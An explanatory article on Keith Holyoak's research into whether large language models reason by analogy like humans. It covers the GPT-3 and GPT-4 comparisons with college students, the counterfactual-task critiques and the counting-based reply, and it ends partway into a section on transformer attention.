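# Keith Holyoak on whether large language models reason like humans

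## Holyoak, analogy and what "reasoning like a human" means

Keith Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), has studied reasoning by analogy for about half a century. In recent years he has also studied it in large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) found in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat college students on many analogy problems. Holyoak takes this to mean that LLMs can solve analogy problems that are new to them. He also thinks that they acquired this ability differently from humans, and that they lack human memory, experience and creative initiative.

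Whether those views are compatible depends on what counts as reasoning and on what people do when they reason by analogy. Holyoak had studied how people use analogies for more than four decades before GPT-3 appeared.

### A career in analogy

According to his CV (UCLA, 2026), Holyoak received his doctorate from Stanford in 1976, spent ten years at the University of Michigan and has been at UCLA since 1986. He also edited *Psychological Review*, a leading journal of psychological theory, from 2016 to 2021. Most of his research concerns how people learn and use abstract relations. According to the UCLA Reasoning Lab's *Keith Holyoak Career Overview*, he and his collaborators tested children, scanned the brains of college students, and studied patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who had trouble combining several relations at once. They also wrote computer models that match up the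 parts of two situations. Holyoak is also a published poet and a translator of classical Chinese verse, and much of what he has written alone about AI concerns poems.

Holyoak uses "analogy" to mean a similarity between relations. In an interview for The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, he used the proverb about two dogs who fight over a bone while a third runs off with it. Two companies can likewise ruin themselves competing and let a rival win. Dogs are nothing like companies, but the pattern of who does what to whom is the same, and a manager who sees it knows something useful about a situation she has never been in.

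### The general and the tumour

The experiment that made Holyoak well known tested whether people could use an analogy of this kind to solve a hard problem. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, took the problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A certain ray will destroy the tumour at high intensity, but at that intensity it also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through. At low intensity it harms neither. The task is to find a way for the doctor to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue.

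The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Few people think of it. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects did, both after he prompted them.

Before showing some of their students this problem, Gick and Holyoak gave them a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that a small group can pass but a large force will set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, which march down different roads and arrive together. The story is the *source*, the familiar situation, and the radiation problem is the *target*, the new one. *Mapping* is working out which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target.

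| Source: the general's story | Target: the radiation problem |
|---|---|
| General | Doctor |
| Army | Rays |
| Fortress in the middle of the country | Tumour inside the body |
| A large force on one road sets off the mines | A strong ray on one path destroys healthy tissue |
| One small group gets through but cannot take the fortress | One weak ray does no harm but cannot destroy the tumour |
| Small groups converge from many roads | Weak rays converge from many directions |

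Gick and Holyoak proposed that a solver goes through three steps. First she represents the story and the problem. Then she maps one onto the other, probably starting from a relation they share. Here the fortress and the tumour are both at the centre of something, so she pairs them, which makes the remaining pairs easier to find. Finally she builds the missing solution by substitution, so that "the general divides the army" becomes "the doctor divides the rays". The mines would blow up the army, whereas the rays do the damage themselves, and this mismatch will hinder a solver who maps in too much detail. It disappears at a slightly more abstract level, where both situations rule out sending the full force by a single route.

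In one experiment, which used only written booklets, 76% of the students who had read the story and knew it might help produced at least the core of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of those who had read no story. Another group read a version in which the general divides his army in the same way, but to put on an impressive parade, and 49% of them produced it. Both versions contained the same solution, so the gap suggests that students were using the similarity between the general's problem and the one they had to solve, not just the idea of splitting something into parts.

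A later experiment in the series has proved at least as important. Students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried the radiation problem. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved it. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well. The students without a hint could almost certainly have mapped it onto the problem, but it did not occur to most of them to use it.

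The experiment had only twenty-seven students, but its finding has held up. Gentner (2025), another leading researcher in the field, cites several later studies in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy* as evidence that people often fail to retrieve a useful earlier case even when it is demonstrably in memory. They tend to retrieve cases that share surface features with the current problem. "Reasoning like a human" therefore covers two different abilities, finding a source case and mapping it onto the new problem, and people are much worse at finding than at mapping.

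### Why nobody expected this from word prediction

An LLM is trained to predict text, and no part of that training is specific to analogy. Developers split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this throughout the text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its training text contained more than 400 billion tokens. OpenAI tuned later versions further, partly with human feedback, to respond appropriately to requests. The finished model answers a question by continuing the question's text one token at a time.

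Cognitive scientists had two reasons to expect little from this. The first was the record of neural networks, which many researchers thought could do well on a narrow task but could not apply what they had learned to a new one. Earlier researchers had trained networks directly on analogy problems, sometimes millions of them. Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 *zero-shot*, without training it on that kind of problem or showing it worked examples, and called its success "extremely surprising".

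The other reason concerns meaning. A child learns words surrounded by objects and with a parent's help. Holyoak (2025) points out in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* that early LLMs could not see, hear or move, and had only the symbols themselves.

Holyoak suggests how learning to predict text might still give a network something close to human concepts and relations. People's grammar, beliefs and habits of thought shaped the training text, so a big enough network might predict it best by working backwards from the patterns on the page to the regularities that produced them. People also use analogies and metaphors all the time, so predicting their sentences probably takes some sensitivity to analogy. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what training *could* produce. Correct answers on a test would fit this explanation, but also several less interesting ones.

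### Three meanings of "mimicry"

The word "mimic" causes confusion in this debate because people use it for at least three different claims. When UCLA announced the GPT-3 results, Ober, in *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, asked whether the technology was mimicking human reasoning or using a new kind of cognitive process. Mimicry in that sense would be an achievement, whereas a critic who says that GPT-3 merely mimics its training data means nearly the opposite.

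Critics ask whether the model is recalling near copies of the problem. An LLM is trained on so much text that a test item, or something very like it, may have been included, and the model could then answer by what researchers sometimes call approximate retrieval. Holyoak and his colleagues had no access to the details of GPT-3's training text, so they wrote new problems. One set consisted of grids of digits with the last cell missing, built on the rules of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known visual intelligence test. Nobody could have published the answers beforehand, but the rules were decades old, so GPT-3 could still have seen problems of the same kind in training.

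Webb and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 solves problems by the process that people use. A model might solve entirely new problems and still work nothing like a person. The size and variety of the training text may have forced GPT-3 to develop something like human mapping. Or GPT-3 may take in a complex problem all at once, where a person with limited memory and attention has to break it into pieces. Webb and colleagues found that problems that were hard for students tended to be hard for GPT-3. This is weak evidence of a shared process, because two quite different methods can both struggle with a problem that has more rules. Whatever the process is, they had no doubt that GPT-3 did not acquire it as a human does, because it needed orders of magnitude more text than any person encounters.

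*Is the output original, and the model's own?* In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2026) credits current systems with "exquisite mimicry" and compares their creativity to the kind behind a meticulous forgery. A forgery lacks authenticity, which Holyoak ties to self-expression and to the creator's individual consciousness. He is not accusing the systems of copying words, since a forger can paint a picture that no old master ever painted.

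Holyoak denies that recall explains the results, treats the process as unsettled, and denies that the output is authentically the model's own. Anyone who treats these as one question can make him seem to contradict himself. In the 2025 essay he calls LLMs "basically imitation machines" and writes that current AI "can only imitate", which sounds like a concession to the critics of his own experiments. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he explains that his team wrote new problems to rule out regurgitation. He then describes solving an analogy as a sophisticated form of imitation, in which one makes the new situation imitate the known one. He is writing about creativity in that passage, but "can only imitate" is still a careless phrase for someone in his position.

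### Shoes and footprints

Holyoak had a way to separate such questions before GPT-3 existed. In *The Spider's Thread*, his 2019 book on metaphor and poetry, he distinguished a shoe from a footprint. A shoe is defined by its function, which is to protect a foot, while a footprint is defined by its origin, because a foot must have pressed it into the ground. When he returned to the comparison in 2026, he called a mark that merely looks right a fake.

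In *Can AI Write Authentic Poetry?*, an extract from the book, Holyoak applies this to machines. He says that a six-legged robot that climbs stairs is of course walking, because walking just is using leglike appendages to cross solid surfaces. If the robot also has cameras, steers around objects and reports what they are, then it sees, and we need not ask first whether its cameras resemble human eyes. He finds definitions by function compelling for perception, attention, memory, reasoning, decision making and problem solving, a view philosophers call functionalism. Whether the machine does these things in a humanlike manner is, he writes, "a further question", and it matters more to cognitive scientists, who want models of people, than to AI researchers who want to get the job done. He puts poetry with the footprint, because he believes that authentic poetry has to come from inner experience.

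Holyoak defines reasoning by its function, as one might define a shoe, so a machine that performs the function reasons. The worry about recall remains, because reasoning by analogy is for coping with new situations, and a system that only looked up stored answers would not be doing that. The range of new problems a model can handle is therefore the evidence that counts under his definition.

The definition is harder to apply to analogy. "Reasoning" may be a purely functional word, but "reasoning by analogy" seems to imply a particular process, that of comparing two situations and matching their relations, or mapping. Webb and colleagues report a consensus among specialists that the human ability depends on this process. They conclude that GPT-3 appears able to reason by analogy, but say they do not know whether it performs any mapping. Their conclusion holds if the phrase means solving the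 problems that people solve by analogy. Someone who thinks analogy requires mapping could accept all the paper's numerical results and still not say that GPT-3 reasons by analogy until there was evidence of mapping from inside the model.

### Whose view the sources give

Some sources tell us more than others about Holyoak's own views. He wrote the experimental papers with two colleagues. Taylor Webb is the first author, Holyoak the second and the UCLA psychologist Hongjing Lu the third on both the GPT-3 paper, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2023, and a 2025 follow-up. These papers are the best evidence of what the models can do because they contain the methods and figures, but they are a less certain guide to what Holyoak himself would say.

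The 2025 essay, which he adapted from his book *The Human Edge* for the magazine *The Psychologist*, helps with that. In it he repeats several of the team's conclusions under his name alone, including, almost word for word, the claim that the models' ability to draw analogies is "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". This shows that he stands by the claim, but it adds no new evidence. The essay is also less precise than the paper. Holyoak writes of testing variants of ChatGPT, whereas the paper's main results come from a version of GPT-3 that the team expressly distinguished from ChatGPT. He is also the sole author of the 2026 paper on creativity, which is based on a comparison of one of his poems with one by a machine, so its value lies much more in its argument than in its data.

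Government Technology's *UCLA Tests Whether ChatGPT Is Smarter Than College Students* quotes Holyoak as saying that the team was "extremely surprised by the results". He probably meant that a prediction had failed, rather than expressing awe at a machine that thinks, because the joint paper describes surprise that a neural network had generalised to problems it had not been trained on.

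## Tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4 against college students

In late 2022 Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem, made of digits, letters, words and short stories. They compared its answers with people's, mostly those of UCLA undergraduates who took part for course credit. The version they used, text-davinci-003, was OpenAI's newest at the time. They also tested GPT-4 on the stories before the paper came out in 2023. Both models are now several generations old, so the scores below are out of date.

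### Digit matrices

The team replaced the shapes of Raven's Progressive Matrices with digits in a three-by-three grid. Here is a problem built on two of their rules:

```
[2 8]   [3 2]   [4 5]
[5 2]   [6 5]   [7 8]
[3 5]   [4 8]   [ ? ]
```

The left digits rise by one along each row, so the missing left digit is 5. The right digits in each row are 2, 5 and 8 in some order, and the bottom row has no 2 yet, so the answer is 5 2. The team called the first rule "progression" and the second "distribution-of-3". A simpler rule repeats the same digit along a row or column. Other problems used logic rules, and in some of these the middle cell contains every digit that appears in either of its neighbours.

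Forty students each solved 32 problems, typing an answer first and then picking one of eight options. The students had instructions and one easy example, but GPT-3 had neither. It received the grid as lines of text ending in an open bracket and answered by continuing the text. For the multiple-choice version, the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to each option and counted the most probable one as its answer, rather than asking it to choose.

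GPT-3 got 80% of the problems right and the students just under 60%, according to Ober. The paper reports the gap as an *odds ratio*, which is GPT-3's odds of a right answer divided by the students' odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A ratio above 1 favours GPT-3. The ratio was 1.88 for typed answers (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91) and 6.27 for multiple choice. Ober's percentages imply a ratio of about 2.7, which need not match the paper's 1.88 because that figure comes from a regression that also takes the type of problem into account.

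These comparisons are with the students' average score. Some students beat GPT-3, and one got every problem right. The team left out three students who got nearly everything wrong and seemed to be answering at random. GPT-3 did better than the typical participant, but people working for course credit do not always try hard, and the typical student might have scored higher with more effort.

The students made about as many errors on the digits as 80 people in an earlier study had made on a pictorial version, so the two tests probably require much the same ability to find rules. But someone looking at pictures has to pick out the shapes, sizes and shading before looking for a rule. GPT-3 could not process images, and it could skip this step because the digits were already separated.

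De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download, and found a significant effect in the same direction, so the result does not depend on one company's private model.

### Letter strings

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell devised the letter problems to test computer models of analogy. For example, the solver sees a b c d turn into a b c e and has to alter i j k l in the same way. The answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

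If the target is i i j j k k l l, the solver has to treat each pair as a single item, which gives i i j j k k m m. Webb and colleagues call this kind of change a generalisation. They used six, including reversing the target and putting an x between its letters, and the hardest problems combined three. In a separate set, the target consisted of words. For example, if a b c changes to a b d, then cold, cool, warm changes to cold, cool, hot. A solver often has to revise her first description of the target before she can see the match. Psychologists call this re-representation and regard it as central to the flexibility of human analogy.

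Fifty-seven students each attempted 28 problems. GPT-3 again did better overall, with an odds ratio of 1.76, but its advantage came mainly from the problems with no generalisation, which required the least re-representation. Each added generalisation cut GPT-3's odds of a correct answer by about half and the students' odds by about a third.

GPT-3 was also somewhat sensitive to wording. The main results come from problems written in brackets under the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:". GPT-3 did worse without that line, or when the problem was written as an ordinary sentence, but it stayed within one standard deviation of the student average. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) later tested how well such results hold under larger changes to the problems.

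The study's letter-string results replicated least well, because Mixtral did not beat the students on them. Much smaller models can now do the easiest items, at least when given worked examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports tests of two small open models, one from the Gemma family and Qwen 3-4B, on three-letter strings. After two worked examples, both largely solved problems in which the last letter moves forward. Moving the first letter back was harder. The Gemma model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

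### Shared difficulties

Webb and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 tended to get the same types of problem wrong as the students did. The correlation between its accuracy and theirs was 0.39 across 32 types of digit matrix and 0.7 across 41 types of letter string, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

They gave this weight because the difficult types were the ones to expect from research on human analogy. People find a rule about the relation between items, such as progression, harder than a rule about which items recur. They struggle more as the number of different rules grows, and they find two sets of items easier to match when the corresponding items line up in space. GPT-3 showed all three effects, and it is not obvious why a system that looked up stored answers would show any of them.

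In another experiment, GPT-3 and 47 different students worked through the digit problems in order of increasing difficulty. In this order, both did almost as well on problems with five rules as on problems with a few. Both did worse on progression problems when these followed a run of distribution-of-3 problems, probably because they mistook the new rule for the old one.

But "similar" overstates the match. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in accuracy between types of problem, and one of 0.7 for about half. The effects also differed in size. Moving the digits of a logic problem out of line roughly halved the students' odds of a right answer but cut GPT-3's by 94%. Perhaps the students lost track of which digits went together, while GPT-3 depended on position in some different way.

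In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) found that models can match people's scores while behaving differently. In one task, "dog" goes with X, "puppy" with x and "cat" with Y, and the solver must work out that "kitten" goes with y. The best models matched people in several conditions, but they were more sensitive than people to the order of the rows and had trouble with an irrelevant row. Musker and colleagues conclude that LLMs may show how such reasoning could work, but are unlikely to show how it does work in people. The question remains open for the digit matrices, which *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) uses as its running example of how hard it is to draw conclusions about human reasoning from a model's correct answers.

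### Words and stories

Digits and letters allow only a few artificial relations, so to test a wider range, the team used four existing sets of word analogies: UCLA's Verbal Analogy Test, questions from the SAT college entrance exam, a set by Sternberg and Nigro, and a set by Jones and colleagues.

| Problem set | Problems | People compared | GPT-3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | 80 | 57 US adults recruited online | As good or better |
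| Sternberg and Nigro | 200 | 20 Yale undergraduates | As good or better |
| SAT questions | 374 | Estimated average of high school students taking the SAT | Better |
| Jones and colleagues | 120 | 241 Wayne State undergraduates | Slightly worse, but in the same range |

One item from the UCLA test is "drive is to car as burn is to ___," with "wood" and "fire" as the choices. The answer is "wood," since one drives a car and burns wood. "Fire" is associated with "burn" at least as closely, so picking the most closely associated word would not reliably give the right answer. On the last set, both GPT-3 and the students did worse when the two word pairs came from distant subjects.

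Results from older versions of GPT-3 suggest where these abilities came from. A version that OpenAI had trained further on computer code did well on digit and letter problems but scored near chance on word analogies. The original version, trained only on web text, did relatively well on the word analogies. Webb and colleagues think that the regular structure of code helped with the formal problems, and that the later version combined both strengths. If so, GPT-3's skill at analogy was more a set of separately acquired abilities than a single one.

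*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) describes a harder test of newer models. GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and four open models supplied the missing word in each analogy themselves, and people then judged the quality of the answers to see whether the models' analogies were better than human ones.

Students clearly did better only on the task that used stories. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The task was to choose which of two other stories was the better analogy. In both, a small country supplies computers to a warlike neighbour. In the first, the neighbour attacks and fails, the country offers to sell it computers, and the neighbour promises peace. In the second, the country sells a computer in return for a promise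 of peace, and the neighbour attacks anyway. Many of the same events occur in both, but the first is the better analogy because only it has the same causes and effects as the hawk's story.

Fifty-four students did this for 18 stories, and 15 of the students made no mistakes. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 0.37 times theirs. It did better on near analogies, where the characters stayed similar, for instance when the hawk became an eagle. The p-values in the paper fit 27 right answers out of 36 on the near analogies and 24 out of 36 on the far ones, and 24 is too few to rule out guessing. GPT-4 did better in an early test. It was almost perfect on the near analogies, and its p-value on the far ones fits 27 out of 36.

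In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), Inani, Kabra and colleagues at Georgia Tech gave the far analogies to four later models, 100 times each. GPT-4o got 82% right, and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models got 85%, the same as the students. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, these figures rose to 89% and 92%. The students' lead had disappeared within about two years, but the stories were old and available online, so the models may have memorized some of them.

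Two other findings make the scores harder to interpret. Inani and colleagues also used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its overall meaning, then picked the target whose numbers were closest to the source's. This got 78% right. A model can therefore beat GPT-3's score on these stories without comparing causes at all, and only scores well above 78% are good evidence that a model is doing more than matching overall meaning. The researchers also checked whether the models and the students found the same stories hard, and mostly they did not. Only the small GPT-4o-mini showed a significant correlation with the students (0.53), and the larger Llama model, which scored highest, matched them least. With 18 stories and some scores close to the maximum, this test could easily miss a real similarity, but its results don't support the idea that models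 with better scores have a more human pattern of errors.

### The radiation problem

The team also gave GPT-3 the problem of the doctor, the tumour and the rays from Gick and Holyoak's 1980 experiments. When they presented the problem on its own, GPT-3's answer was brachytherapy, which means placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour. This is a real treatment, but not the solution the psychologists were looking for.

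GPT-3 proposed the converging rays when the general's story preceded the problem, and it correctly matched the corresponding parts of the two situations when asked. It also found the solution after a less well-known story, in which a laboratory assistant repairs a light bulb with several weak lasers.

The researchers then placed the general's story between two irrelevant ones, about wine merchants and identical twins. GPT-3 again proposed brachytherapy. When they hinted that one of the stories might help, it named the general's story and solved the problem. Most of the students in 1980 had also needed a hint to see the connection.

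The resemblance is striking, but it rests on single transcripts from GPT-3, whereas Gick and Holyoak tested groups of students. GPT-3 could also give the year and journal of their 1980 study. The team found no sign that it had memorised the analogy, but still advised caution. The two failures may have different causes. The students had to recall a story from memory, whereas GPT-3 failed to use a story that was still in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, along with the other two. GPT-3 did worse on a children's puzzle about moving gumballs with simple tools, where it could describe the analogy but often could not turn it into a workable plan.

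### Holyoak's reaction

Holyoak's group had built its own computer model of analogy, inspired by human cognition, and had been comparing it with commercial AI. He told Ober that their model was still the best at analogy problems until December 2022, when Webb got the latest upgrade of GPT-3 and "it was as good or better". Holyoak's surprise is easier to understand given that GPT-3 is a general text predictor and he had worked for years on the view that a machine needs mechanisms designed for analogy.

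Holyoak said GPT-3 "might be kind of thinking like a human", but people do not learn by taking in the entire internet, so it might also be "something brand new", a real artificial intelligence, which he thought would be amazing in its own right. Lu was struck that GPT-3 had made mistakes similar to the students'. Webb pointed out that the team could see only what went into the model and what came out, which was less decisive than they would have liked. Given that evidence, Holyoak was right to leave both possibilities open.

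### Metaphors from poems

Holyoak, who is also a poet, next tested GPT-4 on literary metaphors. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2024) used 55 metaphors from Serbian poems, such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre." They translated the metaphors into English so that they were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 and 39 UCLA students explained what each metaphor meant, and three judges who did not know that a machine was involved scored the answers from 0 to 2.

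GPT-4's average score was higher than every student's. Effort may again be part of the reason. The judges gave zeros to answers that were blank or made no comparison, and 22% of the students' scores were zeros, compared with 2% of GPT-4's. Recall is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4's lead was no larger on the 19 translated metaphors that the researchers found online.

They also reversed the metaphors, turning "A man is a butterfly" into "A butterfly is a man". People often explain such a sentence as if it were in the original order. The students did so half the time and GPT-4 56% of the time, largely for the same metaphors (correlation 0.79). This item-by-item match is much closer than the one Inani and colleagues found for stories.

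Finally, GPT-4 interpreted eight English poems that were unpublished or too recent for its training data. Three were by Holyoak and three by the poet and editor Koon Woon, who graded the interpretations without knowing where they came from. He rated seven excellent and one good. He added, unprompted, that the critic got everything right but had no flair, and "perhaps is an AI program". Woon was the only grader and had no human interpretations for comparison, so his ratings show only that GPT-4 could produce a competent reading.

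By now Holyoak and his co-authors were confident that GPT-4 could interpret new metaphors, though they thought it premature to credit such systems with the full range of literary creativity. They had made no progress on the question "how does it do it?", because they still had no access to the model's training data or internal representations.

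## Altered problems, model internals and the charge of mimicry

Webb and colleagues wrote new problems so that GPT-3 could not have seen the answers. Their critics objected that a new problem can still be very similar to old ones. They proposed changing a familiar problem in a way that makes little difference to a person and checking whether the model can still solve it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had introduced the name *counterfactual tasks* for such altered versions in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. GPT-4 consistently did worse on the 11 they tested than on the standard versions, but well enough to suggest some general ability.

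### Shuffled alphabets

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to letter strings. They put the alphabet in a random order and showed it to the solver along with each problem. This is a simple item of the same kind:

```
g q a m e b f z t n w k o h x r y v j u p d i c s l

b f z t  ->  b f z n
p d i c  ->  ?
```

Here n comes straight after t, so the last letter has moved one step. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s.

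Hodel and West's main test was harder because it also used steps of two letters. Their 121 University of Washington undergraduates still did about as well as on ordinary problems. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six problem types. Its accuracy held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which only require deleting or rearranging letters that are already there. Webb, who had seen GPT-3's results before the students took the test, wrongly expected people to find the altered problems much harder too.

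Hodel and West offered another explanation for why GPT-3 and students did worse on the same problems. People may publish fewer solutions to problems they find difficult, in which case a system that relied on its training text would also do worse on those problems, even if it didn't reason like a person. This explanation is speculative, but it weakens the argument that shared difficulties are evidence of human-like reasoning.

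*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) was a larger study that extended the pair's earlier paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and recruited 263 people online for comparison. On problems with no generalisation, people averaged 75% across the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's scores hardly changed from one alphabet to the next, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. These differences shrank as the problems got harder. With three generalisations, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%, and shuffling the letters made little difference to either.

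Somewhat newer models had similar trouble. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The problems used only rules that children should know, in the Latin alphabet, then in Greek letters, then in an invented list of symbols. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the models did poorly on the altered versions compared with people.

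### The reply about counting

Holyoak and his colleagues accepted that the scores fell but disputed the reason. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet. In the item above, b f z t are letters 6 to 9, and the change replaces letter 9 with letter 10. The target letters are 21 to 24, so letter 24 is replaced with letter 25, which is s. LLMs are known to be bad at counting items in a list, so a model that can reason by analogy might still fail here.

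To test this, Webb, Holyoak and Lu used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. The prompt did not mention code or positions. Their 2024 preprint of the same title reproduces one full response, in which GPT-4 entered the alphabet as a list, looked up the position of each letter and found that the last one had moved two places. It then moved the last letter of the target two places as well.

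GPT-4 got 21.7% of the problems right without code. The version that could run code got 22.5% right when the team told it not to, and did about as well as people when allowed to. This control shows that running code made the difference, and not some other feature of that version. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code helped a little but left it well below people. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly identified how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, although they were never more than two places apart.

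Another detail in the preprint fits the counting explanation. On one type of problem with steps of two letters, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong even though it could run code. In those nine, it didn't use code to measure the step and treated it as one letter. In the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly.

Hodel and West's problems were online before this version of GPT-4's training cutoff, so they might have been in its training data. Webb and colleagues therefore made a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on it. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before the problems appeared did about as badly as the newer one.

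They also looked at the wrong answers, some of which follow a different rule that fits the example just as well, such as swapping the second and fourth letters where the intended rule was to sort them. In the published paper, 38% of the errors GPT-4 made with code were of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study. The match is less impressive than it looks because the two figures come from different sets of problems, and the preprint had put GPT-4's at 46%. Without code, GPT-4's figure in Lewis and Mitchell's sample was 22%.

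### Does the reply work?

The claim that GPT-4 with code did as well as people is based on the team finding no significant difference between them (p = 0.92), which does not show that they were equal. The researchers had to score GPT-4's long answers by hand, so in the preprint they gave it only 120 problems. It got 70 right, and with so few problems its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 67%.

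Lewis and Mitchell's more basic objection is that the problems do not require counting. Nobody needs to know that t is the ninth letter to see that n comes next. When they gave GPT-4 a fictional alphabet and asked for the letter after a particular one, it was right every time.

This seems to conflict with the 10.8% figure because the two checks tested different things. Lewis and Mitchell supplied the relation, "next", and asked for the letter, while Webb and colleagues supplied two letters and asked for the relation. GPT-4 was good at applying a relation it was given and bad at identifying one, though the two teams used different alphabets and versions of GPT-4. Webb and colleagues treat identifying the relation as an auxiliary task that produces the input for analogical reasoning. But a solver who cannot tell what changed in the source has not understood the source, and in Gick and Holyoak's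 1980 account, representing the source is the first step of solving a problem by analogy. So the counting explanation may be correct and still support part of what the critics claim.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that running code is not a human-like solution, since people don't write programs to count letters. But they defend converting the letters into numbers, because people often solve an unfamiliar problem by turning it into a familiar one, and GPT-4 did so without anyone suggesting it. Lewis and Mitchell answer that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string problems to study general mechanisms of analogy. They add that the code helped less with sorting and with repairing a sequence, where converting to numbers is less useful.

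The defence is reasonable but limited. GPT-4 wrote working code for an alphabet that its critics had invented, and mostly explained its correct answers accurately, which is very hard to do by recalling the answers. But its training text presumably contained a great deal of code that looks up positions in lists. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a weaker version of the charge, that GPT-4 succeeds when it can turn a problem into a kind it has often seen. If so, GPT-4 could still be reasoning by analogy, since people rely on familiar problems too, but it would seem to need a closer match than they do.

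### Grids, stories and irrelevant words

The 2025 reply covers only letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices and the stories, with these results:

| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, original | 72% | 81% |
| Empty cell in a random place | 77% | 48% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |
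| Stories, right answer paraphrased (both orders) | 70% | 72% |

Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4's accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that it relied on familiar number sequences. (This version left out the progression rule, since the symbols have no order.) Moving the empty cell from the bottom right corner lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points but caused people no such trouble. GPT-4 could locate the empty cell in all nine positions, so it had not misread the grid. Counting is not an obvious explanation for the drop either. GPT-4 may have done worse because a model can simply continue the text when the gap is at the end, but has to work backwards from later cells when the gap is in the middle.

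The story results are harder to interpret. Unlike people, GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first. Paraphrasing, which removed sentence-by-sentence similarities between the source story and the right answer, lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With 18 stories, the difference between those two drops could easily be chance.

On the basic version of the word-and-letter task that Musker and colleagues devised, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 405B did not score significantly worse than people. The irrelevant row lowered scores by about 25 percentage points for both people and models, while the order of the rows affected only the models' scores.

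The models also did badly when the words were irrelevant. Musker and colleagues replaced the related words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", so that the solver had to ignore the words and continue the pattern in the letters. People's scores fell by about 15 points compared with the basic version, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60. Yet both models could continue the pattern when there were no words, GPT-4 as well as people, so they had the ability they needed but did not switch to it. People had some of the same trouble, and did much worse when only the last word was unrelated.

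Musker and colleagues also found some support for Holyoak's side. GPT-4 did badly on problems where the number of symbols had to match, for example, an animal's number of legs, which the researchers attribute to poor counting. Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people on those problems. But the researchers do not think secondary difficulties like poor counting can explain the effects of row order and unrelated words, which persisted in Claude 3. Their results make it unlikely that the models succeed through mimicry, but also unlikely that they work as people do.

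### What attention might have to do with mapping

Webb and colleagues agree that behavioural tests will not settle how LLMs reason by analogy, and that researchers have to study the models' internal mechanisms. In 2023 they pointed to two features of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most other LLMs, that might help.

Both belong to a component called an attention head, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the head computes three lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens. The closer a token's key matches, the more of that token's value the head passes on. A transformer has many heads in each layer, and each layer works on the output of the one below.

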